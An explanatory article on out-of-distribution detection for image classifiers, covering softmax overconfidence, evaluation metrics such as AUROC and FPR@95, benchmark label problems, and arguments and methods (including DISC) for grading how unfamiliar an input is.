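# Out-of-distribution detection by degree: measuring how unfamiliar an input is

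## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is usually tested

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a new input comes from the same source as a machine-learning model's training data. An OOD detector is the component that makes this decision. It is usually added to an existing classifier without changing how that classifier is trained. Detection matters because a model's accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to its behaviour on other data. Users will upload selfies to an app that recognises food, and a self-driving car will meet objects that never appeared in its training footage. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), argues that in such cases the system should reject the input or hand it to a person.

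### Why an animal classifier finds a cat in a keyboard

A neural network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses will label a photograph of a computer keyboard as one of the three animals, quite possibly with high confidence.

The early layers of the network convert the picture into a list of numbers, its feature vector. Training shapes these layers until cats land in one region of the space of possible vectors (the feature space), and dogs and horses in others. The final layer then computes one raw score, a logit, for each class. Call the logits for cat, dog and horse z₁, z₂ and z₃. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

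p(cat) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

The three probabilities always add up to one, with no share left for "none of these". Suppose the logits for the keyboard are 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so cat gets 54.6 out of 58.3, or 94%. Only the gaps between the logits affect the probabilities, so if all three logits were lower by 100, cat would still get 94%.

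Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of the overconfidence to the exponential in the softmax, which turns a small difference between logits into a large difference in probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training doesn't require a classifier to learn anything beyond what separates its training classes from one another. If most of the cats were photographed indoors and most of the horses in fields, a desk in the background may be enough to give a photo of a keyboard a high cat logit. The same problem affects detectors that measure distances between feature vectors. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes,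 cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' feature vectors overlapped heavily with the cats', and a distance-based detector did barely better than guessing.

### From score to verdict

The training distribution is the source of the training examples, treated as a probability distribution over pictures and their correct labels. An input from that source is in-distribution (ID), and an input from a different source is out-of-distribution (OOD).

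Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) offer a stricter definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*, having found none in earlier work. A second distribution is OOD relative to a first if, for any fraction below 1, some region contains more than that fraction of the second distribution's probability and a vanishingly small amount of the first's. Photographs of cars are OOD relative to a dataset of animals, because a car labelled "car" has zero probability in that dataset. The definition gives only a yes-or-no answer and does not measure how far the second distribution is from the first.

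A detector cannot apply this definition directly, because it has a picture and a trained network but not the two distributions. It works with a substitute:

1. The picture goes through the network.
2. A formula turns some part of the result into a single number, the novelty score. Higher means less familiar.
3. The detector compares the score with a threshold that its developers fixed in advance.
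4. If the score is above the threshold, the verdict is OOD, and the software withholds the class label or calls a person. Otherwise the classifier's answer stands.

The simplest novelty score is one minus the largest softmax probability. Other scores use distances in feature space, likelihood estimates, or disagreement between several models. Developers can set the threshold by scoring in-distribution pictures kept out of training and choosing the value that 95% of the scores fall below.

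Suppose the threshold is 0.30. The keyboard above scores 0.06, so the detector accepts it as a cat. A second keyboard photograph, with logits of 2, 1.5 and 1, gets a top probability of 51% and scores 0.49, so the detector flags it. Both photographs are equally foreign to the training data, so the different results are a fault of the score.

Papers differ on whether a high score means the input is familiar or unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel use the softmax probability as the score, so a high score means familiar. Multiplying by −1 converts between the two conventions.

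### Two kinds of shift, near and far

The keyboard is an example of semantic shift, a change in what the picture shows, because its correct label is not among the classifier's classes. A blurry photograph of a dog is an example of covariate shift. It looks different from the training photographs, but its correct label is still "dog".

Researchers have changed their minds about whether covariate-shifted images, such as a blurry photo of a dog, count as OOD. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), the tests published with Generalized ODIN, a 2020 detector, counted all such images as OOD, whereas later work counted them as ID because a good classifier should cope with them. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) took the later view in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* and built a medical test around it. They trained a classifier to recognise COVID-19 from chest X-rays in one regional collection.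 Chest X-rays from other sources counted as ID, while X-rays of bones and pictures of handwritten digits counted as OOD.

Bones and digits are OOD to different degrees. Researchers roughly divide OOD inputs into near-OOD, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD, which hardly resemble it. Winkens and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, illustrate the difference with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes that include cat, dog, ship and truck. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a leopard is near-OOD because it looks like a cat or a dog, while an orange is far-OOD because it looks like none of the ten classes.

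### The standard test

To test a detector, researchers usually use two existing datasets that have no classes in common. They train a classifier on the training split of the first dataset and label its test split in-distribution (ID). They label all of the second dataset out-of-distribution (OOD). The detector scores inputs from both without access to the labels, and the researchers check how well the scores separate ID from OOD inputs.

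A dataset labelled OOD may contain pictures of ID classes, so it needs cleaning before the test. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, before using it as the OOD set for CIFAR-10.

Two numbers usually summarise the result. Suppose a detector scores five animal photographs (ID) and five photographs of other things (OOD):

| Novelty score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
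|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | ID | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. The curve plots true positives against false positives as the threshold moves. Five OOD and five ID pictures make 25 pairs. The OOD picture that scores 4 ranks above three ID pictures, those that score 6 and 7 rank above four each, and those that score 9 and 10 rank above all five. That makes 3 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 21 correctly ordered pairs, so the AUROC is 21/25 = 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

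The false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR@95, measures a detector's errors at a single threshold. A "positive" is usually an input that the detector accepts as ID. The threshold is set so that 95% of the ID inputs pass, and the FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that also pass. With only five ID pictures, reaching 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold must be 8. The OOD pictures at 4, 6 and 7 also pass, so the FPR@95 is 3/5, or 60%.

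Zhang and colleagues instead treat OOD as the positive class. Their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. On the same ten scores, the threshold drops to 3, the detector flags the ID pictures that score 5 and 8, and the rate is 40%. Anyone comparing FPR@95 across papers has to check which convention each paper uses. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

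FPR@95 is also much more sensitive than AUROC to a few ID inputs with unusually high scores. If the animal at 8 had scored 5.5 instead, FPR@95 (in the common convention) would fall from 60% to 20%, while AUROC would rise only from 0.84 to 0.92.

Neither number depends on how rare OOD inputs are in use. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that passes 95% of ID inputs will raise about fifty false alarms for every OOD input. Hendrycks and Gimpel noted this kind of weakness in AUROC and also reported precision and recall, which depend on the mix of ID and OOD inputs.

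### From a 2016 baseline to shared benchmarks

Statisticians have looked for outliers for many decades, and classifiers that can decline to answer predate deep learning. The name "out-of-distribution detection" is newer. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits it to the 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel, which also established the practice of testing one dataset against another.

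They proposed using the top softmax probability as the score, despite its overconfidence. Detection depends on the order of the scores, which turned out to be fairly good. The digit classifier gave the random noise 91% confidence, but it gave most real digits even more, so the score still separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90. Results were weaker for inputs that were more like the training data. With a network that labelled parts of speech in newspaper text, the score separated tweets from news with an AUROC of 0.80, but weblogs, which are closer to news in style, with only 0.61.

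Many methods followed, with large gains. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN flattens the softmax and slightly alters each picture before scoring it. With CIFAR-10 as ID and shrunken photographs of scenes as OOD, it cut the FPR@95 from the baseline's 33.6% to 3.8%. However, they tuned it on 1,000 pictures from each OOD dataset, and a detector in use has no such sample of the OOD inputs it will receive.

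By then every group was choosing its own datasets, so in 2022 Yang, Wang and colleagues released *OpenOOD*, a shared codebase that ran 35 methods on common tests. Zhang and colleagues followed with version 1.5 a year later. They tuned methods on separate validation images and removed the shrunken scene photographs, whose visible artifacts made detection trivial. On their CIFAR-10 test, ODIN did worse than the softmax baseline, which it had earlier seemed to beat by a wide margin. ODIN's AUROC was 0.83 on near-OOD images and 0.88 on far-OOD images, compared with 0.88 and 0.91 for the baseline. The underlying network was also different, so the cleaner protocol may not explain the whole reversal.

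OpenOOD v1.5 is the nearest thing the field has to a standard. Its main tests are these:

| ID dataset | Near-OOD datasets | Far-OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four |
| ImageNet-1K, and a 200-class subset of it | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

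ImageNet-1K contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. SSB-hard contains images from 980 other categories in the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO is a set of 5,879 images that its makers checked by hand. Recent papers that still use these groups include *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

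Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD datasets for the CIFAR tests into near and far by what the pictures show. They found this too ambiguous for ImageNet because its classes are so varied, so they sorted those datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. "Near" in the ImageNet tests therefore means "hard for detectors", and citing those groups as evidence that nearer inputs are harder to detect would be circular.

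The benchmark also has a full-spectrum version, which adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the ImageNet classes to the ID images. The softmax baseline's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K then falls from 0.76 to 0.61.

Today's detectors do much better on some OOD datasets than on others, although all of these datasets carry the same label, OOD. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 scores with one strong ImageNet classifier on 15 OOD datasets and kept the best result for each dataset. The FPR@95 (the share of OOD images accepted as ID) was 1.2% for iNaturalist's plants, 16.9% for NINCO and 33.1% for SSB-hard. It reached 65.0% on their own dataset, which consists of 655 mislabelled images from ImageNet's validation set that show something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". Vision-language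 models with a generated list of outside categories to match against lowered that rate to about 51%.

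## What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Almost every OOD detector gives each input a score for how novel it is, then turns that score into a yes-or-no verdict using a threshold. The labels that researchers attach to test inputs are also yes-or-no. Developers can change the verdicts by moving the threshold, without retraining. The test labels matter more because researchers use them to decide which detectors are good.

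### How many grains make a heap

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that nobody can sort every test input into ID and OOD without drawing an arbitrary line. They compare the task to the Sorites paradox. A heap of sand that loses one grain is still a heap. Repeating the step eventually leaves a single grain, which is not a heap, yet no single removal seems to have made the difference. Similarly, nobody can say exactly how different a picture must be from the training data before it counts as OOD. Long and colleagues propose measuring how different it is instead of debating whether it is OOD.

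Their examples concern ImageNet benchmarks, which usually sort pictures into ID and OOD by their labels. Long and colleagues describe three ways in which this goes wrong:

- **Similar labels.** "African elephant" and "African bush elephant" are different labels, so a benchmark can put nearly identical pictures on opposite sides of the line.
- **Overlapping labels.** The same can happen with "corn" and "food", although corn is a food.
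- **Incomplete labels.** A picture labelled "athlete" counts as OOD even if the athlete is wearing a T-shirt and "T-shirt" is an ID class.

These examples don't quite establish the paradox. A bush elephant is an African elephant, and the T-shirt is in plain view, so a careful person could correct the labels. The heap is puzzling because the doubt remains even when everyone has all the facts.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test images by increasing factors and measured a classifier's accuracy, which fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4% at factor 2, 55.2% at factor 3 and 37.9% at factor 4. Nothing in this series marks a point where the images become OOD, and more careful labelling would not reveal one. Guérin and colleagues think the boundary is clearer for new classes, since a dinosaur is obviously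 OOD for CIFAR-10. Even there, they ask whether a badly corrupted picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog.

One possible definition removes the ambiguity by calling a set of images out-of-distribution (OOD) if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a level that the user chooses. But this definition depends on the classifier, and it applies only to sets, so it can't be used to decide whether a single photograph is OOD.

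### How far better labels can help

Many disputed labels are mistakes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the datasets commonly used as OOD for ImageNet-1K. They found objects from the 1,000 ID classes in 59.5% of the images from Places (scenes), 57.0% from Species (wildlife and fungi) and 41.6% from SSB-hard, which OpenOOD v1.5 uses as a near-OOD set, but in only 2.5% from iNaturalist (plants).

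Labelling an image OOD when it contains an ID object can make a better classifier look worse. In one picture of an empty desert road, a strong network confidently recognised a pole, which is an ID class, and the benchmark counted this as a failure to detect an OOD image. A weaker network missed the pole, had low confidence, and was scored as correct. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's supposed failures were images that contained ID objects.

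Bitterwolf and colleagues responded by building the hand-checked NINCO set, in which an image counts as OOD only if it contains no ID object, even in the background. They dropped any doubtful image. For example, they excluded photographs of Sumatran orangutans because the ImageNet class has both the general name "orangutan" and the Latin name of the Bornean species. Northern elephant seals count as OOD because they are not sea lions. In the team's survey of existing datasets, unclear images never made up more than 6.7% of a sample, so most of the damage came from fixable errors.

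This is a strong defence of binary labels for new classes, but Long and colleagues object that checking by hand is slow and introduces the checkers' own biases. Dropping the orangutans from a test also does not settle how a detector should treat them, and users may still photograph them.

Anyone checking whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) also needs to know what the in-distribution classes include. The creators of RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents, never published definitions of its categories. Other researchers later used receipts and business cards as OOD inputs for classifiers trained on it, but *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found receipts in the training category "budget" and business cards in "resume".

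### Two detectors with a perfect AUROC

Suppose that every label is correct. Two detectors score the same eight inputs:

| | Four ID inputs | Two near-OOD inputs | Two far-OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| Detector B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 5, 6 |

Pairing each of the four ID inputs with each of the four OOD inputs gives 16 pairs. Both detectors give the OOD input the higher score in every pair, so both have an AUROC of 1 and an FPR@95 of 0.

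Pairing each of the two near inputs with each of the two far inputs gives another four pairs. Detector A scores the far input higher in all four, and detector B does so in none. If these were detectors for a CIFAR-10 classifier, B might rate a leopard as more novel than an orange.

AUROC cannot show the difference because it compares OOD inputs only with ID inputs. Reporting near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, as OpenOOD does, would not help, since both detectors have an AUROC of 1 on each group. A test has to compare near inputs with far inputs directly, for instance by counting the near-far pairs that each detector ranks correctly.

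With the threshold at 4.5, detectors A and B give every input the same label. But suppose reviewers have time for only two flagged inputs and raise the threshold to 6.5. Detector A now flags the two far inputs, and detector B flags the two near ones. Only A is useful if the reviewers want to see the most unfamiliar inputs first.

Real detectors fall somewhere between the two. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared the scores that several detectors gave to different kinds of OOD input, with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. The detectors largely agreed on the order. Flipped CIFAR images, and images altered to fool the classifier, scored closest to the ID images, while butterflies and handwritten digits scored as more novel. However, the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily, so many individual pairs must have been out of order even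 though the average order was stable. The AUROC was high and did not reflect these errors.

### Probability, distance and harm

How OOD an input is can mean how likely it is to have come from another source, how far it is from the training data, or how much harm acting on the classifier's answer would cause. These quantities are easy to confuse because they often rise together.

A yes-or-no label leaves out how far an input is from the training data and how much harm a mistake would do. The viceroy, for example, is a butterfly that looks almost exactly like a monarch except for a black line across its hindwings. ImageNet-1K has a class for monarchs but none for viceroys, so the probability that a viceroy is OOD is 1, but its distance from the training data is tiny, at least in appearance. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection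 and Its Application to ImageNet*, tested 525 ImageNet classifiers, and every one labelled more than half of the viceroy photographs as monarchs. This mistake hardly matters in an app for casual walkers, but it could ruin a survey of monarch numbers. Galil and colleagues keep viceroys in their test by default but let users remove them, because some tasks can treat the two species as one.

**Probability.** A detector usually has only the picture, so it cannot be certain that a viceroy is a new class. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat the incoming inputs as a mixture of ID and OOD inputs. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an input x is OOD:

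P(OOD | x) = p(x | OOD) P(OOD) / [p(x | OOD) P(OOD) + p(x | ID) P(ID)]

P(OOD) is the prior, the share of all inputs that are OOD. The ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID) is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common such an input is among OOD inputs than among ID inputs. With a prior of 1% and a likelihood ratio of 20, the probability is

(0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99) = 0.20 / 1.19 ≈ 17%.

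The probability that an input with a warning sign is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the other 9,900 are in-distribution (ID), and the sign appears in 20% of the OOD inputs and 1% of the ID inputs. Then 20 OOD inputs and 99 ID inputs have the sign, so only 20 in 119, or about 17%, of the inputs with the sign are OOD. In a benchmark with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, about 95% would be.

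Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues prove that changing the prior probability that an input is out-of-distribution changes a detector's probabilities but not their order. AUROC depends only on the order, so the prior does not affect it. A detector can have an excellent AUROC even if its scores are badly wrong as probabilities.

A yes-or-no label leaves out how far an input is from the training data. An input can be far away and still be more likely ID than OOD. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which ID inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and +2 are equally far from the centre of the ID data. Suppose half of all inputs are OOD. At +2, the OOD curve is about 7.4 times as high as the ID curve, so the probability of OOD is 88%. At −2, the ID curve is about 400 times as high as the OOD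 curve, so the probability is about 0.25%.

The probability that an input is out-of-distribution depends on which other inputs might arrive, and developers seldom know that in advance. They can measure the input's distance from the training data without knowing it, although they still have to choose how to measure that distance.

You can't tell from a yes-or-no OOD label whether the classifier will get an input wrong. Guérin and colleagues tested how many of a classifier's errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They simulated the detector by using the true ID/OOD labels to reject every OOD input and accept the rest. In 18 experiments where the OOD inputs came from new classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. The missed errors were on ID inputs, which a perfect OOD detector accepts by definition. The share was even lower when the OOD inputs were ID images that had been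 blurred, brightened or otherwise altered. In those experiments, the detector also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

The same conflict appears with real detectors. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that detectors based on a network's internal features were better at recognising OOD medical images than detectors based on its confidence, but worse at recognising when the network's diagnosis was wrong. Even a score that predicted errors perfectly would not measure harm, because some errors are far more harmful than others.

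### The case for keeping two labels

An input either came from the training source or did not, which is one objection to grading unfamiliarity. A binary label records this well, but it leaves out how far the input is from the training data. A viceroy butterfly and a gasket are both new to a classifier trained only on other butterflies, but hardly anyone would call them equally new.

Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) also depends on what counts as a source. If a hospital replaces its scanner, it is unclear whether its new X-rays come from a different source. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal criticise the usual definition of OOD as a difference in distribution, and distinguish four kinds of OOD data that researchers conflate. Some philosophers hold that a word like "heap" has an exact boundary that nobody can discover. Even if "OOD" had such a boundary,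 the people labelling the test images couldn't use it.

Another objection is that the software can often only give an answer or withhold it. If the threshold is fixed and every input above it gets the same response, the order of the flagged inputs makes no difference, as with detectors A and B at 4.5. But developers have reasons to move thresholds. If the share of OOD inputs rises from 1% to 10%, an input with a likelihood ratio of 20 has a 69% probability of being OOD instead of 17%. The harm from a mistake may change too. There may also be more than two possible responses. Jaziri and colleagues point out that some flagged data are corrupt and best discarded, while others are worth using for further training. That choice depends on the kind of shift as well as its size.

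A binary label is enough if people have already fixed the boundary and will treat everything beyond it alike. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers designed it, such as limits on the aircraft's position and the weather. A monitor can check whether a landing meets these conditions. Conditions just outside a limit may be almost the same as those just inside, but the check is still unambiguous because the engineers chose the limit. Writing such a specification is often difficult, though. Dario and colleagues note that developers often turn to machine learning because they cannot specify the conditions fully.

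Binary labels are also enough for a first comparison of detectors, because a detector that cannot separate ID from OOD inputs at all is not worth evaluating further.

The most serious objection to grading is that it requires a reference ordering, which may be arbitrary. Li and colleagues warn that different notions of a "typical" input can lead to very different detection behaviour, with no clear reason to prefer one. Ordering by difficulty also depends on the classifier. Galil and colleagues sorted OOD classes into levels by how hard they were for each model to detect, and most classes appeared in every level for at least one model. For their graded benchmark, IS-OOD, Long and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, as the "referee" that measures distances, but a different model might produce a different order.

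Binary labels also require arbitrary choices. When Guérin and colleagues needed a set of OOD images for their experiments, they chose a brightness factor of 3, although they had argued that no factor marks the boundary. An ordering can require less agreement than a cutoff. People who disagree about whether a factor of 2 is OOD can still agree that a factor of 3 is further from the original, and that a gasket is further from a monarch than a viceroy is.

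Other pairs have no obvious order. A viceroy in good light is a new species, but it looks more familiar than a monarch, a known species, at brightness factor 4. Which is more novel depends on whether the subject or the appearance matters for the task. Researchers should leave such pairs out of the test unless they can first decide which of the two matters.

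## Deciding which differences count, and whether one number can express them

Grading novelty requires deciding which kind of difference to measure. An input can differ from the training data in what it depicts, how it looks, or how difficult it is for a particular model. Ranking inputs by one of these can produce a different order from ranking them by another.

### Three pictures in three orders

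A classifier trained on photographs of dog breeds, including beagles, might receive three new pictures: a photograph of a breed missing from training, a pencil sketch of a beagle, and a photograph of a keyboard.

The sketch is the most familiar of the three in meaning, because "beagle" is a known class. The new breed is next because it is still a dog, and the keyboard is the least familiar because it isn't an animal.

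The new breed is the most familiar in appearance, since its photograph has the same fur, grass and sofas as the training pictures. The keyboard comes next, because it is still an ordinary colour photograph. The sketch is the least familiar, since its grey lines on white paper are unlike anything in the training set.

Difficulty depends on the network. Suppose the classifier's top class has a probability of 94% for the keyboard, 70% for the new breed and 45% for the sketch. If we treat low confidence as difficulty, and difficulty as unfamiliarity, the keyboard now ranks as the most familiar picture.

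| What is graded | Most familiar | Middle | Most novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Sketch | New breed | Keyboard |
| Appearance | New breed | Keyboard | Sketch |
| Difficulty for this model | Keyboard | New breed | Sketch |

A different network or a different definition of difficulty could reorder the bottom row. If difficulty means the chance of a wrong answer, the keyboard and the new breed tie at 100%, because the classifier can only answer with the name of a known breed. The sketch ranks below them if the classifier ever gets such sketches right.

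The most useful order depends on the job. Biologists looking for unrecorded species in camera-trap photographs want to grade differences in meaning. A hospital checking whether a new scanner has changed its X-rays wants to grade differences in appearance. A team deciding which answers to double-check wants to grade difficulty, although the keyboard example shows the risk of measuring difficulty by the model's own confidence.

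Researchers often decide which differences count by choosing their test data. Han, Wang and Vaze point out that researchers in OOD detection test on images from different datasets, whereas those in open-set recognition, a neighbouring field, test on images from different categories. A new dataset usually differs from the training data in both meaning and appearance, so a detector can succeed by picking up only the image style. Test builders can try to separate meaning from appearance, for instance with features from CLIP.

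Researchers have to decide whether even a trivial alteration counts as a difference. Jaziri and colleagues count horizontally flipped photographs as a kind of OOD input. A flipped photograph of a dog still looks normal, but a flipped page of text is hard to read, and a flipped chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side.

### Scores that disagree about butterflies

The choice of score can determine which differences count, even if nobody made that decision deliberately. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the detectors that Jaziri and colleagues tested largely ranked the same kinds of input as most novel. The ImageNet results were less consistent. Two of the scores they compared were the energy score, which is high when a classifier's logits are low, and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class of training vectors. The table gives the AUROC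 of each score for three OOD datasets.

| OOD dataset | Energy score | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.83 | 0.64 |

An AUROC of 0.15 is far below chance, which means the energy score usually rates CIFAR-10 images as more like the training data than the ID test images are. The two scores also rank the datasets differently, with digits the most novel by energy and the least novel by Mahalanobis distance.

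One plausible explanation is that the scores respond to different kinds of unfamiliarity. ImageNet has classes for cats, dogs, trucks and some butterflies, so CIFAR-10 and the butterflies are partly familiar in meaning. CIFAR-10's tiny, blurred pictures are much less familiar in appearance. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, and its setup may have hurt the classifier-based scores, because Jaziri and colleagues shrank all the ImageNet pictures to 64 by 64 pixels. Still, a team that picked either score from a leaderboard would also have been choosing how to rank the datasets by unfamiliarity.

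### What two shifts can hide behind one score

Jaziri and colleagues argue that choosing a different score would not fully solve the problem. They prove that almost any single score fails to distinguish some shifts from each other or from no shift at all.

Let P be the distribution of ID inputs, and let φ be a score that turns each input x into one number, φ(x). The condition is that different inputs sometimes share a score. More exactly, there must be a set T of score values such that

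- P(φ(X) ∈ T) > 0, so ID inputs receive these scores with some positive probability, and
- for almost every t in T, the conditional distribution P(X | φ(X) = t) is not concentrated on a single input.

Then there are two distributions Q₁ and Q₂, different from P and from each other, such that φ(X) has the same distribution under P, Q₁ and Q₂. For any set R of scores that a detector rejects,

P(φ(X) ∈ R) = Q₁(φ(X) ∈ R) = Q₂(φ(X) ∈ R).

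The detector therefore flags inputs from Q₁ and from Q₂ exactly as often as it wrongly flags ID inputs. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved in 2021 that one such distribution exists. The newer proposition adds a second, which makes it possible to ask whether two shifts can be told apart.

The proof builds Q₁ and Q₂ by moving probability around among inputs that share a score. For each score t in T, split the inputs with that score into two groups, A and B, that both have positive probability. Choose a number λ between 0 and 1. To make Q₁, multiply the probability of everything in A by λ, then rescale so that the probabilities at score t add up to what they were before:

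- q₁(x | t) = λ p(x | t) / C for x in A
- q₁(x | t) = p(x | t) / C for x in B
- C = λ P(A | t) + P(B | t)

Shrinking B instead of A gives Q₂. Each score keeps its total probability, so the distribution of scores stays the same even though the mix of inputs that receive each score changes.

Suppose the training source contains four pictures in equal shares, showing a cat indoors, a cat outdoors, a dog indoors and a dog outdoors. A score gives 1 to any cat and 2 to any dog. Let A be the indoor pictures and B the outdoor ones, with λ = 1/3.

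| Picture | Score | P | Q₁ | Q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | 1 | 25% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Cat outdoors | 1 | 25% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Dog indoors | 2 | 25% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Dog outdoors | 2 | 25% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

Q₁ is a shift towards outdoor pictures and Q₂ a shift towards indoor ones. Under all three distributions, half of the pictures score 1 and half score 2, so no threshold on this score can detect either shift, let alone its direction.

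The proposition proves only that, for each score, there is some pair of shifts the score can't distinguish. It doesn't identify the pair, so a particular score may still easily separate butterflies from handwritten digits. The shifts in the proof also only change the proportions of inputs that were already possible under P, so the result doesn't cover new kinds of input, such as an image of a keyboard given to an animal classifier.

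The theorem also isn't an argument for using several numbers. Its proof only requires that some different inputs share a score, and that score can be a list of a hundred numbers. A longer list makes such matches rarer and leaves less room for the hidden shifts, but the theorem doesn't measure by how much.

A simpler, everyday reason to use several numbers is that different kinds of unfamiliar input call for different fixes. Suppose a new breed differs from the training data by 3 units in meaning and 0 in appearance, while the sketch of a beagle differs by 0 in meaning and 3 in appearance. A score that adds the two numbers gives both pictures a 3. Anyone who sees only the total can't tell whether to add a class to the classifier or collect more drawings of the classes it already has.

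A single score can still order inputs along one chosen axis. The score in the table separates cats from dogs perfectly, even though it does not reflect whether they are indoors. Similarly, a score that rises with each increase in brightness could correctly rank a series of brightened photographs, even if it also rises for new breeds, as long as only brightness changes within the series. If the test mixes brightened photographs with new breeds, the ranking depends on how much brightening counts as much as one new breed. The score sets that equivalence whether or not its developers chose it.

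### DISC and the kind of shift

To recover the kind of shift, Jaziri and colleagues developed DISC (diffusion-based statistical characterization). It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures and that is better known as a way of generating them. The method runs as follows:

1. Train a diffusion model on ID pictures, so that it becomes good at cleaning up pictures of that kind.
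2. Take a new picture x and add random noise of strength σ, which gives a noisy picture x_σ.
3. Let the model estimate the clean picture. Call the result D_σ(x_σ).
4. Measure the discrepancy between x_σ and D_σ(x_σ) in several ways. The measures include the average squared difference between pixels, a comparison of local structure, a perceptual distance computed by another network, and differences in texture and in fine and coarse detail.
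5. Repeat for other noise strengths, 20 in the CIFAR-10 experiments and 10 in the ImageNet ones.
6. Join all the measurements into one long vector, s(x). With M measures and N noise strengths, it has M × N entries.

The different measures matter because a shift can be obvious in a picture but barely change a network's internal features, or the reverse. A few black pixels stand out in the picture but hardly affect the features, while a picture altered to fool a classifier looks normal but produces very different features. Noise strength also matters, since light noise destroys only fine detail and heavy noise leaves little but the overall layout.

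Plain detection still requires reducing the vector to one number. Jaziri and colleagues used an isolation forest fitted only to ID vectors. It repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a point as unusual if it is quickly separated from the rest. On ImageNet, DISC's average AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the best of the ordinary scores. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.83, slightly below the Mahalanobis score's 0.84. The ordinary scores did little better than guessing on ImageNet, with several near 0.5. The shrunken pictures may account for some of DISC's lead there.

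In the more interesting test, a small neural network learned from labelled examples to identify which kind of OOD input a picture was. It received either one ordinary score, all the ordinary scores together, or the DISC vector. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the kinds were butterflies, digits, flipped pictures, pictures with a black patch, and pictures altered to fool the classifier.

| Information given to the network | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 as ID | Accuracy, ImageNet as ID |
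|---|---|---|
| Best single ordinary score | 53% | 23% |
| All ordinary scores together | 71% | 34% |
| DISC vector | 71% | 62% |

The middle row is the most informative. On CIFAR-10, keeping ten or so existing scores side by side did as well as DISC, so the improvement there came from having several numbers, not from the diffusion model. On ImageNet, the diffusion model made a large difference. Using only the best single noise strength lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, which suggests that most of the benefit came from using varied measures and a smaller part from repeating them at many noise levels.

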